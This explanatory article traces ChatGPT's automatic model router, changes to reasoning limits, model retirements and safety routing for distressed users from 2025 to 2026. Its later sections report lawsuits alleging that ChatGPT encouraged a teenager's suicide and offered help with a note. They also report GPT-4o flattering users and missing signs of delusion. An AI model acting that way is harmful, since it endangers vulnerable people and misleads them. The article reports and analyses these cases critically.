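Each message counts equally toward a usage limit, whether the model reasons for five seconds or two minutes. At launch, Plus users had no setting for how long the model reasoned. OpenAI added one on 17 September 2025 for people who selected GPT-5 Thinking, after complaints that answers took too long. Plus and Business users could choose between Standard and Extended. Pro users also had Light, the quickest, and Heavy, which reasoned longest.

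Extended was the level Plus users already had, but Standard became the new default. Subscribers who didn't change the setting therefore received less reasoning per message than the week before, while the limit stayed at 3,000 messages. Those who chose Extended kept the old level, and ChatGPT remembered their choice.

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI cut the thinking time of the Standard and Light levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the current model at the time, because it had seen that users preferred faster answers. The same update shortened Extended by mistake. OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. For 25 days, people who chose Extended had received less reasoning than before. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes cover all of these changes in one entry, dated 4 February.

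OpenAI did not give the size of the cuts in seconds or tokens, or publish accuracy figures from before and after them. Shorter reasoning may not have hurt answers to easy questions, but it probably made some answers to hard ones worse. OpenAI also warned that it tunes each model separately, so the Standard setting does not give the same amount of thinking on one model as on its successor.

In June 2026 OpenAI dropped the Light level and renamed Standard to Medium, Extended to High, and Heavy to Extra High. At that point, ChatGPT used Medium, the default level, when it automatically switched Plus and Pro users to reasoning. The default level's reasoning time therefore also affected subscribers who had never selected reasoning themselves.

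### What free users could count on before August 2026

After automatic switching ended for them, Free and Go users had to request reasoning through a menu beside the text box. By June 2026, Go subscribers could request it for 10 messages every five hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. They could also send 160 ordinary messages every three hours, the same limit as Plus subscribers.

OpenAI no longer published a numerical limit for the Free tier. It described the limit as "dynamic" within a five-hour window and said it could vary with the market, the state of the system, abuse prevention and the person's own usage. OpenAI could therefore tighten the limit when its computers were busy, and two free users could have different limits on the same day.

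People who exceeded the limit on ordinary messages also waited longer for better models. Their fallback in early April 2026 was still GPT-5 Instant Mini, although OpenAI had already replaced the main fast model three times, with versions 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. GPT-5.3 Instant Mini became the fallback on 9 April, and GPT-5.5 Instant Mini replaced it on 6 July. The model picker did not show these changes because OpenAI does not list fallback models there.

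### Unlimited text and the Think button

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Free and Go users would get unlimited text chats and a new Think button for harder questions from the following week, both subject to guardrails against abuse. Free users would no longer drop to a fallback model after reaching a text limit. The change largely delivered the unlimited free chat that Altman's roadmap had outlined a year and a half earlier, but with a newer model than GPT-5.

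OpenAI's announcement did not make entirely clear whether "unlimited" covered Think as well as ordinary chat. Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* reported that it did, as long as users did not combine Think with other tools. A free user can therefore use Think on typed logic puzzles as often as they like, but will eventually reach a limit if they keep attaching photographs of the puzzles. Image generation, voice and data analysis have separate limits.

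Single conversations also have a maximum length. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, a user who reaches it has to start a new chat or, in some cases, can upgrade to continue. A summary can carry over some of the context but may lose earlier instructions. The limit matters most for long pieces of work, where reasoning is also likely to be useful.

The rules for free users had not changed by early December 2026. In its release notes, OpenAI announced a move to GPT-6 for Free and Go in October, with no new limits on text. In its FAQ, it still promised unlimited everyday messages and did not list Think among the features with separate limits. The Think button is in the message box on a computer, but phone users have to open a menu and choose "Think harder".

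Free users can request reasoning for text without a fixed limit, but they have only one level of thinking. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) notes that they do not get the slider that subscribers use to adjust it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists Medium and High for Plus subscribers, and those two levels plus Extra High and Pro for Pro subscribers. These stronger levels run on larger models and have usage limits, for which OpenAI gives no general figure there. When subscribers reach a Thinking limit, ChatGPT may continue with another model.

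It is unknown how many free users press Think. Very few used the reasoning button they had before GPT-5, so removing the limit may do little for users who don't ask for reasoning.

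## From automatic switching back to manual choice

OpenAI designed GPT-5 so that people would not have to ask for reasoning. Over the next thirteen months, starting five days after the release, it gave most of them that choice back, and its explanation changed during that time.

### August 2025: the old models go and come back

When OpenAI gave an account GPT-5, it removed the older models at the same time, with no notice period. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) lists eight of them: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3, o4-mini and three variants. Existing conversations continued with the nearest new model, so a chat with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5 and a chat with o3 reopened in GPT-5 Thinking. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

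Many people on Reddit's ChatGPT forum objected, above all to losing GPT-4o. Around noon the next day, 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o." He said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. At first, according to VentureBeat, subscribers had to turn on a setting for older models to see it. On 12 August OpenAI put it back in the model picker by default for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users, for whom GPT-4o had been the standard model, did not get it back.

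The same update gave GPT-5 three modes. In Auto, the router chose the model, while Fast used the fast model and Thinking used the reasoning model. Subscribers could already select GPT-5 Thinking, so the main addition was Fast, which let them rule out a long wait. OpenAI expected most users to want Auto but said some would find the extra control useful.

Another setting brought back o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and added GPT-5 Thinking mini. GPT-4.5 returned only for Pro users because it needs so many GPUs to run. Plus subscribers who turned the setting on had at least eight options, compared with seven the day before GPT-5 came out. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* concluded that complexity "can't be eliminated, only shifted".

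### Attachment to GPT-4o

The protest combined two largely unrelated complaints. One came from people who wanted GPT-4o back. Willison quotes a Reddit user who accepted that GPT-5 was built to be stronger at coding and complex reasoning but relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and emotional nuance. The user found GPT-5 different enough to get in the way of that work.

Better routing would not have helped users who wanted GPT-4o, because the router chose between two other models. Benchmarks did not help either. Willison, who mostly used ChatGPT for research and code, said he had no idea how to test a model for emotional nuance.

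Some of this attachment worried OpenAI. In a post the week before the release, the company acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also said ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, without giving them the answer. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison reports, saw an ethical difficulty, because ChatGPT ought to be more careful with such questions but people who already relied on it for advice could experience the sudden change as a loss. OpenAI's release notes did not present the withdrawal of GPT-4o as protection for these people, and the model's quick return to paying users makes that motive unlikely.

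On 15 August, OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a warmer default personality, after users had found the first version too reserved and professional. It added small touches, such as "Good question" or a brief acknowledgement of the user's circumstances. OpenAI said it found no increase in sycophancy (excessive flattery) in internal tests. Altman had said he wanted a tone warmer than GPT-5's but less polarising than GPT-4o's, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was exploring customisation for each user as the longer-term answer. By December, users could adjust ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm and use of emojis separately.

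A similar dispute arose over ChatGPT's voice feature, which was unrelated to the router. On the day it released GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it would retire the older Standard Voice Mode after 30 days. On 9 September it postponed the retirement because it had heard that the old voice was "special to some folks". People evidently objected to losing a familiar version of ChatGPT even when no router was replacing it.

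### Distrust of the router

The other complaint was about the router itself. The choice of model can greatly change an answer, so subscribers who knew what to expect from o3 could no longer predict what they would get. Within a day of the release, the researcher Ethan Mollick advised people to select Thinking themselves if they could, or to add words like "think harder" to a message to improve their chances of reaching the reasoning model.

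The Decoder reported that some users found the router opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of using it to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. The sharp cut in subscribers' limits on reasoning messages and the router's failure on its first day encouraged that suspicion.

Neither users nor experts had a way to check. William Falcon, the head of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that systems combining several models had existed since about 2018. Because OpenAI's models are a black box, he said, outsiders could not rule out that GPT-4 had used routing too. Perhaps OpenAI was only being more open about it now. If so, the announcement led people to distrust a feature they might already have used without noticing.

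OpenAI responded with the three modes, higher limits and a label showing which model had produced an answer. The label appeared when a user hovered over the regenerate button. Subscribers who saw that the router had chosen the fast model could run the question again with Thinking, but the label did not show why the router had made that choice.

Because OpenAI introduced the router and withdrew the old models on the same day, the backlash is poor evidence of how people felt about routing. A subscriber who wrote an angry post on 8 August may have been upset about losing GPT-4o, getting a bad answer from the broken router, or hitting the new limits. OpenAI would have learned much more about users' views of routing if it had added an Auto mode to the old menu and changed nothing else.

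### The case for choosing on the user's behalf

OpenAI had good reasons to try a router, because the menu it replaced had worked badly for most people. Willison, though critical of the sudden withdrawal, called that menu a notoriously bad design. Many people had stayed with the default, GPT-4o, which was more than a year old, and so had missed later improvements.

Subscribers had the same problem. Before GPT-5, few Plus users used a reasoning model on a given day, although they were paying for access to several. The share who did more than tripled within days of the release. This suggests that, while some had no hard questions on a given day, many had questions that the router would have sent to a reasoning model.

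The people who complained were also probably not typical users. People who post about model names on Reddit know that the models differ and have a favourite. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, most ChatGPT users do not know that it contains models with different abilities, and many of those who do know cannot tell which one suits a question. These users cannot make an informed choice from a menu of models.

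The August compromise served both groups reasonably well, since Auto remained the recommended mode and subscribers who disliked it could choose another. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November, it kept Auto and left the GPT-5 models in a menu of older models for three months so that subscribers could compare them with the new ones and switch at their own pace.

### December 2025: "to maximize choice"

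On 11 December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and ended automatic switching on the Free and Go plans. Go was a subscription costing about $5 a month that OpenAI had launched in India in August and extended to 98 countries by the end of October. Users on both plans now received answers from GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu in the message box. OpenAI mentioned the change at the end of its note on the new models and said it was meant "to maximize choice".

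That description is strange because, by OpenAI's own account, free users could "still" choose reasoning. They gained no new option and lost the automatic one. A switch to turn the router on or off would have given them more choice, and Plus and Pro subscribers already had the equivalent in Auto. At best, the change spared free users from waiting for slow answers they had not requested, a problem OpenAI had already addressed with an "Answer now" button that cuts the reasoning short.

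OpenAI gave a somewhat different reason to WIRED, which first reported the change. The company said user feedback showed that people on the Free and Go plans preferred the standard chat experience. OpenAI did not publish the feedback, but the claim is plausible and fits the company's later decision to shorten the default thinking time because users preferred faster responses.

A more specific explanation comes from a single unnamed source, whom The Decoder describes only as familiar with the situation. This person said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily active users, one of OpenAI's main measures of success. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question, and some people apparently did not want to wait.

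The router gave reasoning to few free users, but it could still have had a measurable effect on daily use. If 7% of free users receive a reasoned answer on a given day, the figure Altman gave in August, and the wait leads one in twenty of those people to stay away the next day, the number of daily free users falls by 0.35%. Outsiders would not notice a loss of that size, but OpenAI could measure it by comparing accounts with and without the router. The company says it runs continual experiments on thinking time to balance quality against speed, but whether it ran one on the router is unknown.

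This account is consistent with OpenAI's, since a company may reasonably call it feedback when people leave because answers are slow. But a fall in daily use is a commercial problem for OpenAI even if the slower answers were better for the people who received them.

The other explanation is cost, though the evidence for it is circumstantial. Reasoning takes more computing power, the router had increased its use, and free users bring in little money. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many free users not to look at which model they had. Those users would presumably also have to select Thinking again on every visit. With reasoning off by default, OpenAI could keep it available to everyone and still save money, because most people would never open the menu.

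OpenAI kept automatic switching for Plus and Pro, which does not help decide between these explanations. Subscribers probably ask harder questions, so they have more reason to wait. They are also less likely to stop using a service they pay for, and their fees help cover computing costs. The company told WIRED that it might bring the feature back for free users once the technology had improved, which suggests it saw the router's performance, or the speed of the models behind it, as part of the problem.

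### Should OpenAI have taught people to wait?

The Decoder thought OpenAI had drawn the wrong lesson. It argued that decades of computing have taught people that faster is better, but the most capable AI models are slow, so OpenAI should have explained the value of slower answers instead of taking them away. It thought "Answer now" made sense only as a way to keep people engaged, and that anyone who wanted a good answer should ignore it.

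This argument has some merit, because people cannot want a kind of answer they have never heard of, and OpenAI had done little to introduce free users to reasoning before it began switching them automatically. If daily users did fall, that shows some people disliked waiting, but not whether they would have minded as much if they had known what the extra time was for.

But reasoning adds a lot to some answers and almost nothing to others, so users would be wrong to conclude that slower is better. They would have to learn when to wait, a judgement the router was supposed to make for them.

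A TechRadar writer gave an example of that judgement in March 2026. The writer would use Thinking to ask how long computer memory prices were likely to stay high, and Instant to ask how fast a jumbo jet flies. But the writer also admitted to getting distracted after waiting ten seconds for anything on the internet.

People would probably learn fastest by comparing a fast answer with a reasoned answer to one of their own questions. OpenAI made this a little easier in March, when it simplified the menu for running a question again with Thinking or Pro. The router could also have helped by giving a fast answer and then offering to work on the question for another minute. ChatGPT would still have used the router's assessment of the question, but people could have seen what the extra time added or refused it.

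### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February. On 13 February it also removed GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, the models it had released to replace GPT-4o.

Altman had promised plenty of notice. The dates in OpenAI's release notes allow a comparison:

| Model | OpenAI announced the retirement | Retirement date | Notice |
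|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first withdrawal | At the release of GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 93 days |
| GPT-4o, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 29 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

GPT-4o had prompted the promise of plenty of notice, but its users got 15 days, the shortest notice for any model whose retirement was announced in advance. They had known since August that its return might be temporary, but 15 days still seems less than what was promised.

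Altman had also said that usage would decide how long GPT-4o stayed. When OpenAI announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 in May, it said it was "continuing to retire older models with limited usage", which implies that few people had still been using the models it removed in February. Those few could still have been strongly attached to GPT-4o, which only subscribers had been able to select since August 2025.

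Developers kept access to GPT-4o, at least for the time being. In June 2026, OpenAI still listed it among the older models that administrators could turn on for a whole Enterprise or Edu workspace. Employees whose company had enabled it could apparently keep using it, even though individual subscribers could not buy access.

By then OpenAI had a general rule that a model stays in ChatGPT for 90 days after its successor appears. The company, which had once removed eight models overnight, did not connect the rule with the events of August 2025, but the rule may be the protest's most lasting result.

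### Auto moves into the settings

In August 2025, OpenAI expected most people to want Auto, but in March 2026 it began to make automatic switching less prominent. On 17 March, it reduced the model picker to Instant, Thinking and Pro and moved Auto behind a "Configure" button, where subscribers still had it as a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking". OpenAI wrote that the change was meant to make it easier to choose the right level of reasoning.

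The setting was initially on for anyone whose last chat had used Auto. TechRadar described it as on by default, which would have been true for most people if most had been using Auto. For Auto users, the change affected the menu more than the answers. Someone who selected Instant could still get an answer from the reasoning model.

Automatic switching also gave Plus subscribers a smaller context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. According to OpenAI's help page from June 2026, they got a window of 256,000 tokens only when they selected Thinking by hand, while Instant had 32,000. A subscriber who pasted in a very long contract therefore had a reason to select Thinking manually, even if the router would have recognised the task as hard.

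ChatGPT always displayed a trace of its reasoning when the user had selected Thinking, but it might not when the router had switched to Thinking and the reasoning was brief. This spared users a distracting message, but it also meant they could not always tell when automatic switching had helped them, so they had less reason to miss it.

On 10 June OpenAI renamed the thinking levels and moved the control for automatic switching into ChatGPT's general settings. Instant could now switch to Medium if the user allowed it. On 6 August OpenAI added a slider for thinking effort. Business Today (2026) reported the next day that Plus and Pro users could still let ChatGPT detect when a question needed more thought.

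### September 2026: the end for Plus and Pro

Less than six weeks later, on 14 September, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users worldwide, keeping it only for safety. It also removed the feature's setting, by then called "Higher intelligence", from ChatGPT on the web.

This time OpenAI did not explain why it removed the feature, but it pointed out that people could still select more thinking in the model picker. In another release note from the same day, OpenAI justified a new default for health data by reporting that more than 70% of the people concerned already chose that setting. It gave no such figure for automatic switching, though it could presumably have counted how many subscribers had left the feature on.

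The retirement also changed how users could control reasoning through their prompts. When GPT-5 was released, a subscriber could make reasoning more likely by writing "think hard about this", and Mollick's advice relied on a similar phrase. By October 2026, OpenAI was warning Plus and Pro users that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" or "think deeply" would not change its thinking level. Users now have to change it with the slider. This is an odd limitation for a system that people operate by writing to it, and anyone who learned the old trick may keep using it without realising that it no longer works.

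Better fast models may be part of the explanation. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, OpenAI found that answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, the subscribers' model from August, than with GPT-5.5 Instant. As fast answers improve, fewer questions justify waiting for reasoning. However, OpenAI did not present the result as a reason for ending automatic switching, and the comparison does not measure how much reasoning still improves the new model's answers.

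The limits on reasoning may also have mattered. Under the June rules, reasoning triggered by an automatic switch did not count towards a Plus subscriber's weekly allowance. Ending automatic switching put almost all of a subscriber's reasoning under that allowance. This would have made OpenAI's costs easier to predict, but no one at the company has said that this was the purpose.

### What Business, Enterprise and Edu kept

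OpenAI did not treat its plans for organisations alike. By the autumn of 2026, the position was as follows:

| Plan | Automatic switching for harder questions | How to get more reasoning by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Ended on 11 December 2025 | Think |
| Plus and Pro | Ended on 14 September 2026 | Slider in the model picker |
| Business | Still available, with a setting to control it | Model picker |
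| Enterprise and Edu | Ended, except in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing | Model picker, within limits that administrators set |

Business, the successor to the Team plan, is the clearest exception. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* says that ChatGPT can add reasoning while Instant is selected and that members can adjust this under "Higher intelligence", the setting that Plus and Pro users had lost on the web. Automatic reasoning may count towards a member's reasoning allowance even though the menu still shows Instant, so someone who never selects a higher level could use up part of the allowance without noticing.

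Enterprise and Edu lost automatic switching more quietly. In June 2026, their model picker still had an Auto option that switched between Instant and Thinking. By autumn, Instant no longer moved to a higher level in ordinary workspaces, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* list a new model picker on 13 August but contain no announcement from late July to late October that automatic switching had ended. The change may have come with the new picker, but OpenAI did not give a date.

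Employees and students who use ChatGPT through a workspace also only partly control which model they use. Since 13 August, administrators have been able to set the default model and reasoning level for new chats, or let ChatGPT start from each member's last choice. They can also withhold models. For many members, the employer or university now in effect makes the choice that OpenAI's router used to make.

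### Which automatic choices survived

Automatic reasoning remained in Business, which suggests that the technology had not simply failed. OpenAI would have little reason to leave a useless feature in a product it sells to companies. Some Enterprise and Edu workspaces kept medical routing, and older models there can still redirect requests for personal finance features. These tasks are narrower than judging the difficulty of any message, and a router may do them better.

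OpenAI kept making other decisions for its users. In April 2026 it introduced Fast answers on every plan. When someone asks a common factual question, such as which American football team has won the most Super Bowls, and ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready, it gives that answer without consulting the person's past chats. Users can turn the feature off. GPT-6, released in October, automatically chooses whether to present an answer as text, a diagram or an interactive tool.

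On the consumer plans, OpenAI removed the automatic choice that made people wait and added one that saves them time. This is independent evidence for the unnamed source's explanation of the December change, but it fits the cost explanation equally well, since a ready-made answer presumably costs much less to deliver than a reasoned one.

It is harder to explain why OpenAI improved automatic switching in August 2026 and then, five weeks later, ended it for the subscribers who had just received the improvement. The original router could change ChatGPT's manner from one message to the next, because it switched between two models with different styles. OpenAI worked on this in August, writing that moving from Instant to a higher level should feel as if the model were taking extra time, without a change of tone or style. That would have removed one of the main objections to automatic switching.

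The wait may always have been the greater problem, which a consistent tone didn't fix, or very few subscribers may still have had the feature turned on. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing similar accounts with and without automatic switching, and publishing how often people in each group came back the next day and how often they got a correct answer to a hard question. The Decoder's criticism would be justified if people with the router got better answers but came back less often, while OpenAI was right to remove the router if their answers were no better.

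## Automatic switching for safety

In late September 2025, less than two months after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave the router a second use. ChatGPT began sending some messages in sensitive conversations to a different model, even if the question was easy or the user had selected another model. For Plus and Pro subscribers, this safety switching continued after automatic switching for difficult questions ended.

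### The events behind it

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son over several months and offered help with a suicide note, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Other people also sued, and by February 2026 a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. The plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

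OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, posted on 26 August 2025, refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who used ChatGPT during acute crises. The company conceded that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI's classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful content, also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. ChatGPT could miss dangers other than self-harm too. If someone who had not slept for two nights said they were invincible and could drive around the clock, it might respond with curiosity and so encourage the belief.

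A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI expected better answers partly because these models spend longer working through the context. It had also trained them with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model written safety rules and has it reason about them before answering. In the company's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick.

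This evidence was indirect, because most people in distress are not trying to trick the model, and tact and good judgement matter more for them than resistance to tricks. Greater consistency was more relevant, given the failures in long conversations, but OpenAI's announcement did not compare fast and reasoning models on conversations with people in distress.

### From trigger to answer

OpenAI began testing the switch on the last weekend of September. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, posted after users noticed the switch.

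Suppose a subscriber has selected GPT-4o for help with a short story. Halfway through, they write that they have barely slept for a week and no longer see the point of anything. The system detects possible distress and sends that message to a model that OpenAI considers better suited to it, which replies in the same chat. If the next message is about the story's plot, GPT-4o can answer again, because the system routes each message separately. ChatGPT does not announce the switch, but according to Turley it will name the active model if the user asks.

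OpenAI later published examples of the answers it wants in such conversations. In one, a frightened user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply acknowledges the fear, makes clear that no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise, and suggests talking to a professional or someone the user trusts.

The trigger seemed to widen between the announcement and the test. OpenAI had given acute distress as its example, whereas Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", which could cover much ordinary conversation. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* says it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be. The Decoder described a technical review by a user called Lex, who found that harmless emotional or personal messages often caused a switch, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. Others confirmed similar results, but such tests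 cannot show how often the switch happened in everyday use.

Sources also differ on which model handles the switched messages. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* names GPT-5 Thinking, while Turley wrote of "a reasoning model or GPT-5" designed to take extra care. Users found a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", which The Decoder described as stricter, and apparently another, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", for possible requests for something illegal. Safety switching therefore may not always have led to a reasoning model, even during the first week.

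### The reversal of 3 October 2025

On 3 October OpenAI updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and changed the rule. It said Instant "now performs just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on questions from people in distress. ChatGPT would send these conversations to Instant if the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, so that help came faster. In describing the rule, OpenAI did not mention users who had selected a reasoning model, who presumably kept it.

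For users of Auto, this reversed the September plan after only a month. Messages that showed signs of distress now went to the fast model instead of a reasoning model. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could still be switched to another model for a message, but the replacement no longer had to be a reasoning model.

Speed is a good reason for the change, since a person in a crisis should not have to wait a minute for a reply. Instant also costs less to run, although OpenAI did not mention cost. The claim that Instant was just as good is harder to assess, because OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published later that month, compares the updated Instant with the version of 15 August and gives no scores for GPT-5 Thinking.

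If the claim is right, a fast model could gain the advantage that OpenAI had attributed to reasoning models through further training. This would be good for safety, because the vast majority of ChatGPT use happens at the lowest reasoning settings, such as Instant. In August 2026 OpenAI gave this as its reason for testing mental health safety at those settings.

### How common these conversations are

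OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimates how many people the problem affects:

| Area | What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | Explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
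| Emotional reliance | Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of messages is defined more broadly than the share of users because it also includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan. OpenAI defined emotional reliance as an unhealthy attachment, for example one that crowds out a person's relationships or obligations. It did not count simply enjoying a chat with the model.

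ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.15% is about 1.05 million people and 0.07% is 490,000. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Tom's Guide wrote that OpenAI had confirmed that over a million users a week express suicidal intent, but OpenAI referred less definitely to potential planning or intent. The figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed or helped, because many of them would have been in distress without it.

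Rare events are difficult to count, and OpenAI warned that its system has to tolerate false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. For example, if 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented) would find 1,350 real cases but also flag 9,985 other users. About 88% of its alarms would be false, and counting every alarm as a real case would give a prevalence of 1.1%, more than seven times the true figure. OpenAI did not explain how, or whether, it corrected its estimates for false alarms, and said that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

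The same arithmetic applies to the router. Even if its detector is accurate, most of the people the router switched could have been in no danger, which would fit Lex's findings about harmless messages. Such a system may still be worthwhile if a false alarm only gives someone a slightly stiff answer, while a missed case could lead to a death. OpenAI has not published error rates for this use of the router either.

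### How far the answers improved

OpenAI reported large improvements from the October update, measured in three ways:

| Area | Fall in undesired answers in real use, compared with GPT-5 of 15 August | Fall in undesired answers as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated score, 15 August to 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 answers) | 27% to 92% |
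| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 answers) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 answers) | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI counted an answer as undesired if it did not fully follow the company's own behaviour guidelines for these conversations. On the day it published the figures, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. It extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added a section discouraging language likely to isolate people or make them dependent on the assistant.

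More than 170 mental health clinicians helped by writing ideal answers or rating the models' answers. Their ratings are the most persuasive of the three measures because they did not depend on an automated grader. They are also the least favourable to the new model, which still gave about 61 undesired answers for every 100 from GPT-4o in hard conversations about psychosis and mania. Pairs of clinicians agreed on their verdict between 71% and 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

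The 65% reduction in bad answers in real use matters more to the public, but it is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting rate. It could mean a fall from 20 bad answers in 100 to seven, or from two to 0.7. OpenAI also measured the reduction against the version of GPT-5 that it had just made warmer. Its figures do not include the original version from 7 August, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warmer personality had made answers to people in distress worse.

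The automated scores need the most caution. Language models did the grading, and OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A test made from one model's failures will favour almost any successor, even one that fixed those failures but introduced others. On the two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, the gains were much smaller, from 87% to 93% for conversations about intent and from 81% to 89% for requests for instructions.

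OpenAI's October post describes 92% as the share of answers "compliant with our desired behaviors", but the system card addendum reports nearly identical scores on a test of whether the model avoided disallowed content. A reply can avoid disallowed content and still be cold or useless, so if these are the same tests, the post overstates the result. Willison complained in November that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what was in the tests. OpenAI did keep using them, making mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard pre-release checks from GPT-5.1 onwards.

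None of these figures isolates the effect of switching. They mostly compare versions of a model, and for suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributed the fall measured in real use to the improved model and additional safeguards together. The update probably did more than the router because it changed the default model's answers for everyone. To measure what switching added, OpenAI would have to take messages that triggered it, collect answers from the selected model and its replacement, and ask clinicians to compare them without knowing which model wrote each.

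### Risks that build up over time

A message may look harmless on its own when earlier messages would have made its meaning clear. OpenAI said in October that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm that it had chosen for their difficulty. This was progress on the weakness it had admitted in August.

In May 2026, OpenAI extended this work across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If someone shows signs of suicidal intent in one chat and asks a seemingly innocent question in another, the summary can lead ChatGPT to answer more carefully.

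In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI again did not give the starting rates. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy matters because a false note about someone's state of mind could affect later conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

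With this method, the same model receives more information and adjusts its answer, so a user can keep the model they chose.

### The dispute over unannounced switching

Many subscribers discovered safety switching when they noticed that their answers had changed. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield quoted one user who wrote, "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance." Users could not turn the feature off. Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house.

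In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a Plus subscriber reported that ChatGPT moved GPT-4o chats to a more restricted GPT-5 and kept them there, whatever the subject. Customer support attributed this to the safety routing test. But Turley had said switches were temporary, and the subscriber suspected a fault. ChatGPT had also switched the subscriber away from the chosen model after a question about the politics of an imaginary company.

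Turley explained to the protesters how the switch worked and said OpenAI wanted to learn from real use before a wider rollout. Many experts and users welcomed the safeguards, according to BusinessGhana, though others thought OpenAI was treating adults like children.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for overriding the user's choice. GPT-4o had a record of flattering people and missing signs of delusion, and some of the users most attached to it may have been among the most vulnerable. Those users might have been the first to opt out if OpenAI had allowed it. Also, someone who chose GPT-4o for help with a novel may not have considered which model should answer during a crisis.

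The lack of notice is harder to defend. A user has to suspect a switch before asking about it, and asking may not reveal it. Because the router chooses again for each message, the question "Which model are you?" could go back to the model the user selected, which would truthfully give its own name. If Lex was right that questions about the model's persona also triggered the switch, asking could cause one. A small label on each affected answer would have avoided both problems. OpenAI might worry that a label would feel like a rejection to someone in distress, but Turley did not give this as a reason.

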